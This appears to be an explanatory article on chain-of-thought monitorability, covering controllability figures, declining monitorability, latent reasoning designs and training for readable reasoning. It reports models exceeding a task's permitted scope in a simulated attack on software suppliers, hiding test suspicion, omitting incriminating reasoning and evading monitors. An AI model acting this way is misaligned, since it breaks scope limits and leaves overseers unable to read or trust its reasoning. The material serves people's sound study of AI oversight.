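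Written reasoning also helped the evaluators interpret another AISI test. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack was outside the task's permitted scope. Astra often acknowledged that scope in its reasoning before going beyond it, which its actions alone wouldn't have shown. But the attacks became much less common when the prompt stated that anything not listed was out of scope. The clearer wording might have made less difference if Astra had already fully represented the limits and disregarded them. Its written acknowledgement was probably accurate, but it didn't show how the model had interpreted the rule.

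Written reasoning can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, although the activation descriptions suggest that models often don't write this suspicion down. In a November 2026 study of six models, OpenAI found written suspicion in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, its coding assistant, the figure was 4.6 to 23.5 percent, Exame reports.

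### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra

Written reasoning is less informative if a model can easily change it while still solving the problem. Researchers measure this *controllability* by giving the model instructions about its chain of thought, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. If a model can leave a word out on request, a reader can infer less from that word's absence.

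OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as good news. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the rate at which models followed instructions about their reasoning ranged from 0.1 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10 percent. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 37.8 to 69.3 percent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, wrote in its reasoning that this was a mistake, and then used it four more times.

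Later OpenAI models did much better:

| Model | Instructions about reasoning followed | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750–1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750–1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750–1,250 tokens |

The first two figures come from The Decoder and the other three from Financial Express. Ten thousand characters of English are roughly 2,500 tokens, and longer reasoning is harder to control, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The 1.7 and 60.9 percent figures were measured at the same length, and the rise between them is far too large to dismiss as a difference in method.

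Monitorability also fell, with the system card reporting a "substantial decrease" from previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decrease. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. However, Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring than others.

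OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour it no longer detected. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so missed detections probably don't explain all of the improvement.

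Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the best the company has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. The company's interpretability team found that its successor, Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so the finding probably applies to both.

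### Better predictions, less need for text

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of where these changes come from. It tracked controllability and the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. Better initial training and some changes to the network's design improved that ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability.

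The result for reinforcement learning differs from the researchers' March finding that a common form of it cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. The effect may depend on what the training rewards or on the starting model. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

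Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the quality of the company's initial training in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is *log-perplexity*, the average surprise at the token that actually comes next in a text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct next token at three positions, the terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.07. Raising e to the power of minus the average gives a typical probability for the correct token, here 34 percent. OpenAI calculated the published values on its internal code. The last column in the table shows these values converted in the same way, assuming natural logarithms.

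| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems for OpenAI | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Written reasoning greatly improves what a model can do, but OpenAI notes that it doesn't lower perplexity. Perplexity is measured on fixed text, so the model gets one forward pass per token and can't write notes in between. Perplexity is therefore a rough measure of what a model can do in a single pass, with no intermediate text for a reader to inspect.

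In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, published in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity values hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI's progress in the first period came mostly from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which do much of their additional computation in readable text. If the figures are right, more of the recent progress has come from the forward pass.

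The curve warrants caution. OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, and the published values may not correct for this. The test uses little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Comparing models that share a tokenizer is safer. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which uses OpenAI's tokenizer, scored 0.819 on the same text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

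Pachocki expects methods of checking a model's alignment to degrade further as perplexity falls. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and stay within it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, he described the ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring as "progressively diminishing" in an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026).

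Developers could slow the trend by using smaller models that reason for longer. Inc. Russia reports OpenAI's earlier finding that such a model can sometimes match a larger one with shorter reasoning and is easier to monitor. But it uses more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

### Reasoning in vectors

A network that can feed its own activations back into itself doesn't need to write out intermediate results. This is called *latent reasoning*, though some writers call it "neuralese". Researchers have tried two main designs.

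In December 2024, researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". For part of the reasoning, Coconut skips choosing a token and uses the final residual stream as the input to the next pass. They found that one vector could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required searching through alternatives, but worse on school mathematics.

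*Recurrent-depth* models instead run the same group of layers several times before they write each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion weights in early 2025, and it did better on reasoning tasks when it repeated the layers more times. If the four-layer model in the earlier example ran its layers twice, it could apply the rule eight times and write 515 without first writing 35.

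By autumn 2026, recurrent depth had moved beyond small research models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before writing each token of the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* identifies the method as recurrent depth and adds that some critics read too much into it. OpenAI's models still write a chain of thought, but it may contain fewer of the intermediate steps because the models can do more computation between tokens.

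An inspector would lose much more if vectors replaced the text altogether. In the earlier example based on Llama 3.1 8B, a token conveyed at most 17 bits, while the final vector could hold 65,536, nearly 4,000 times as many. A reader can understand the token at once but needs a lens, a probe or a verbalizer to interpret the vector. Each of these tools requires white-box access and can mislead.

Replaying the computation would also become harder. With an ordinary model, an auditor who has the weights and the finished text can recompute all the activations in a single pass, apart from small rounding differences. This still works with recurrent depth, because she has every token and can repeat the loops at all positions together. With a design like Coconut, the inputs to later steps are vectors that don't appear in the text, so she would have to save them or recompute them one after another.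 Rounding differences could also build up, because each vector passes them on to the next step, whereas a written token removes them by always having the same embedding.

Reasoning is also harder to edit when it is in vectors instead of text. Anyone can change "35" to "36" in a chain of thought and predict the new answer, but to make the same change in a vector, a researcher first has to find out how the model represents 35.

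### Keeping the text informative

Training can make written reasoning less useful even if the network's design stays the same. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during reinforcement learning, then investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. A Redwood Research reviewer wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the additional concern he would otherwise have had.

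Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to train in the opposite direction. They reward reasoning for its *mutual information* with the model's output, which is the amount of uncertainty about the output that the reasoning removes:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so the entropy of its answer is 0.69. If the reasoning always reveals which answer will follow, the remaining entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 0.69. If the model writes the same reasoning in both cases, the mutual information is 0. Computing the reward doesn't require a monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one.

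The researchers tried this training on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to obscure it from a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the training made it easier to predict unsafe responses from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the answer.

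This reward wouldn't necessarily solve the problem that the hint experiment exposed, because a false argument for A predicts the answer A just as well as an admission that the model followed the hint. The method makes the reasoning agree more closely with the output, which helps a monitor anticipate what the model will do, but the real cause of the answer can still be missing from the reasoning.

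### Who can read the full reasoning

Anyone who runs an open reasoning model can read every token it writes. DeepSeek also showed users R1's full chain of thought in its own app when it released the model in January 2025. Companies with closed models have mostly shown users less of the reasoning.

When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning and API customers saw none of it. OpenAI said it hid the full reasoning because of user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning. It argued that monitoring would work best if the company didn't train the reasoning to follow its content rules, but the reasoning might then be unsuitable for users. Competitors could also use the full text to train their own models.

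Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning visible in February 2025, but switched to summaries with Claude 4 that May, saying this helped prevent misuse. Google also moved to summaries for Gemini that month, presenting them as a clearer format for developers.

A second model typically writes such a summary, so the reader depends on that model as well. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the reader can't tell whether the original reasoning did. Outsiders therefore can't properly repeat the hint experiment on a model that returns only summaries.

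Even government evaluators may face restrictions. Exame reports that, for a time, OpenAI asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.
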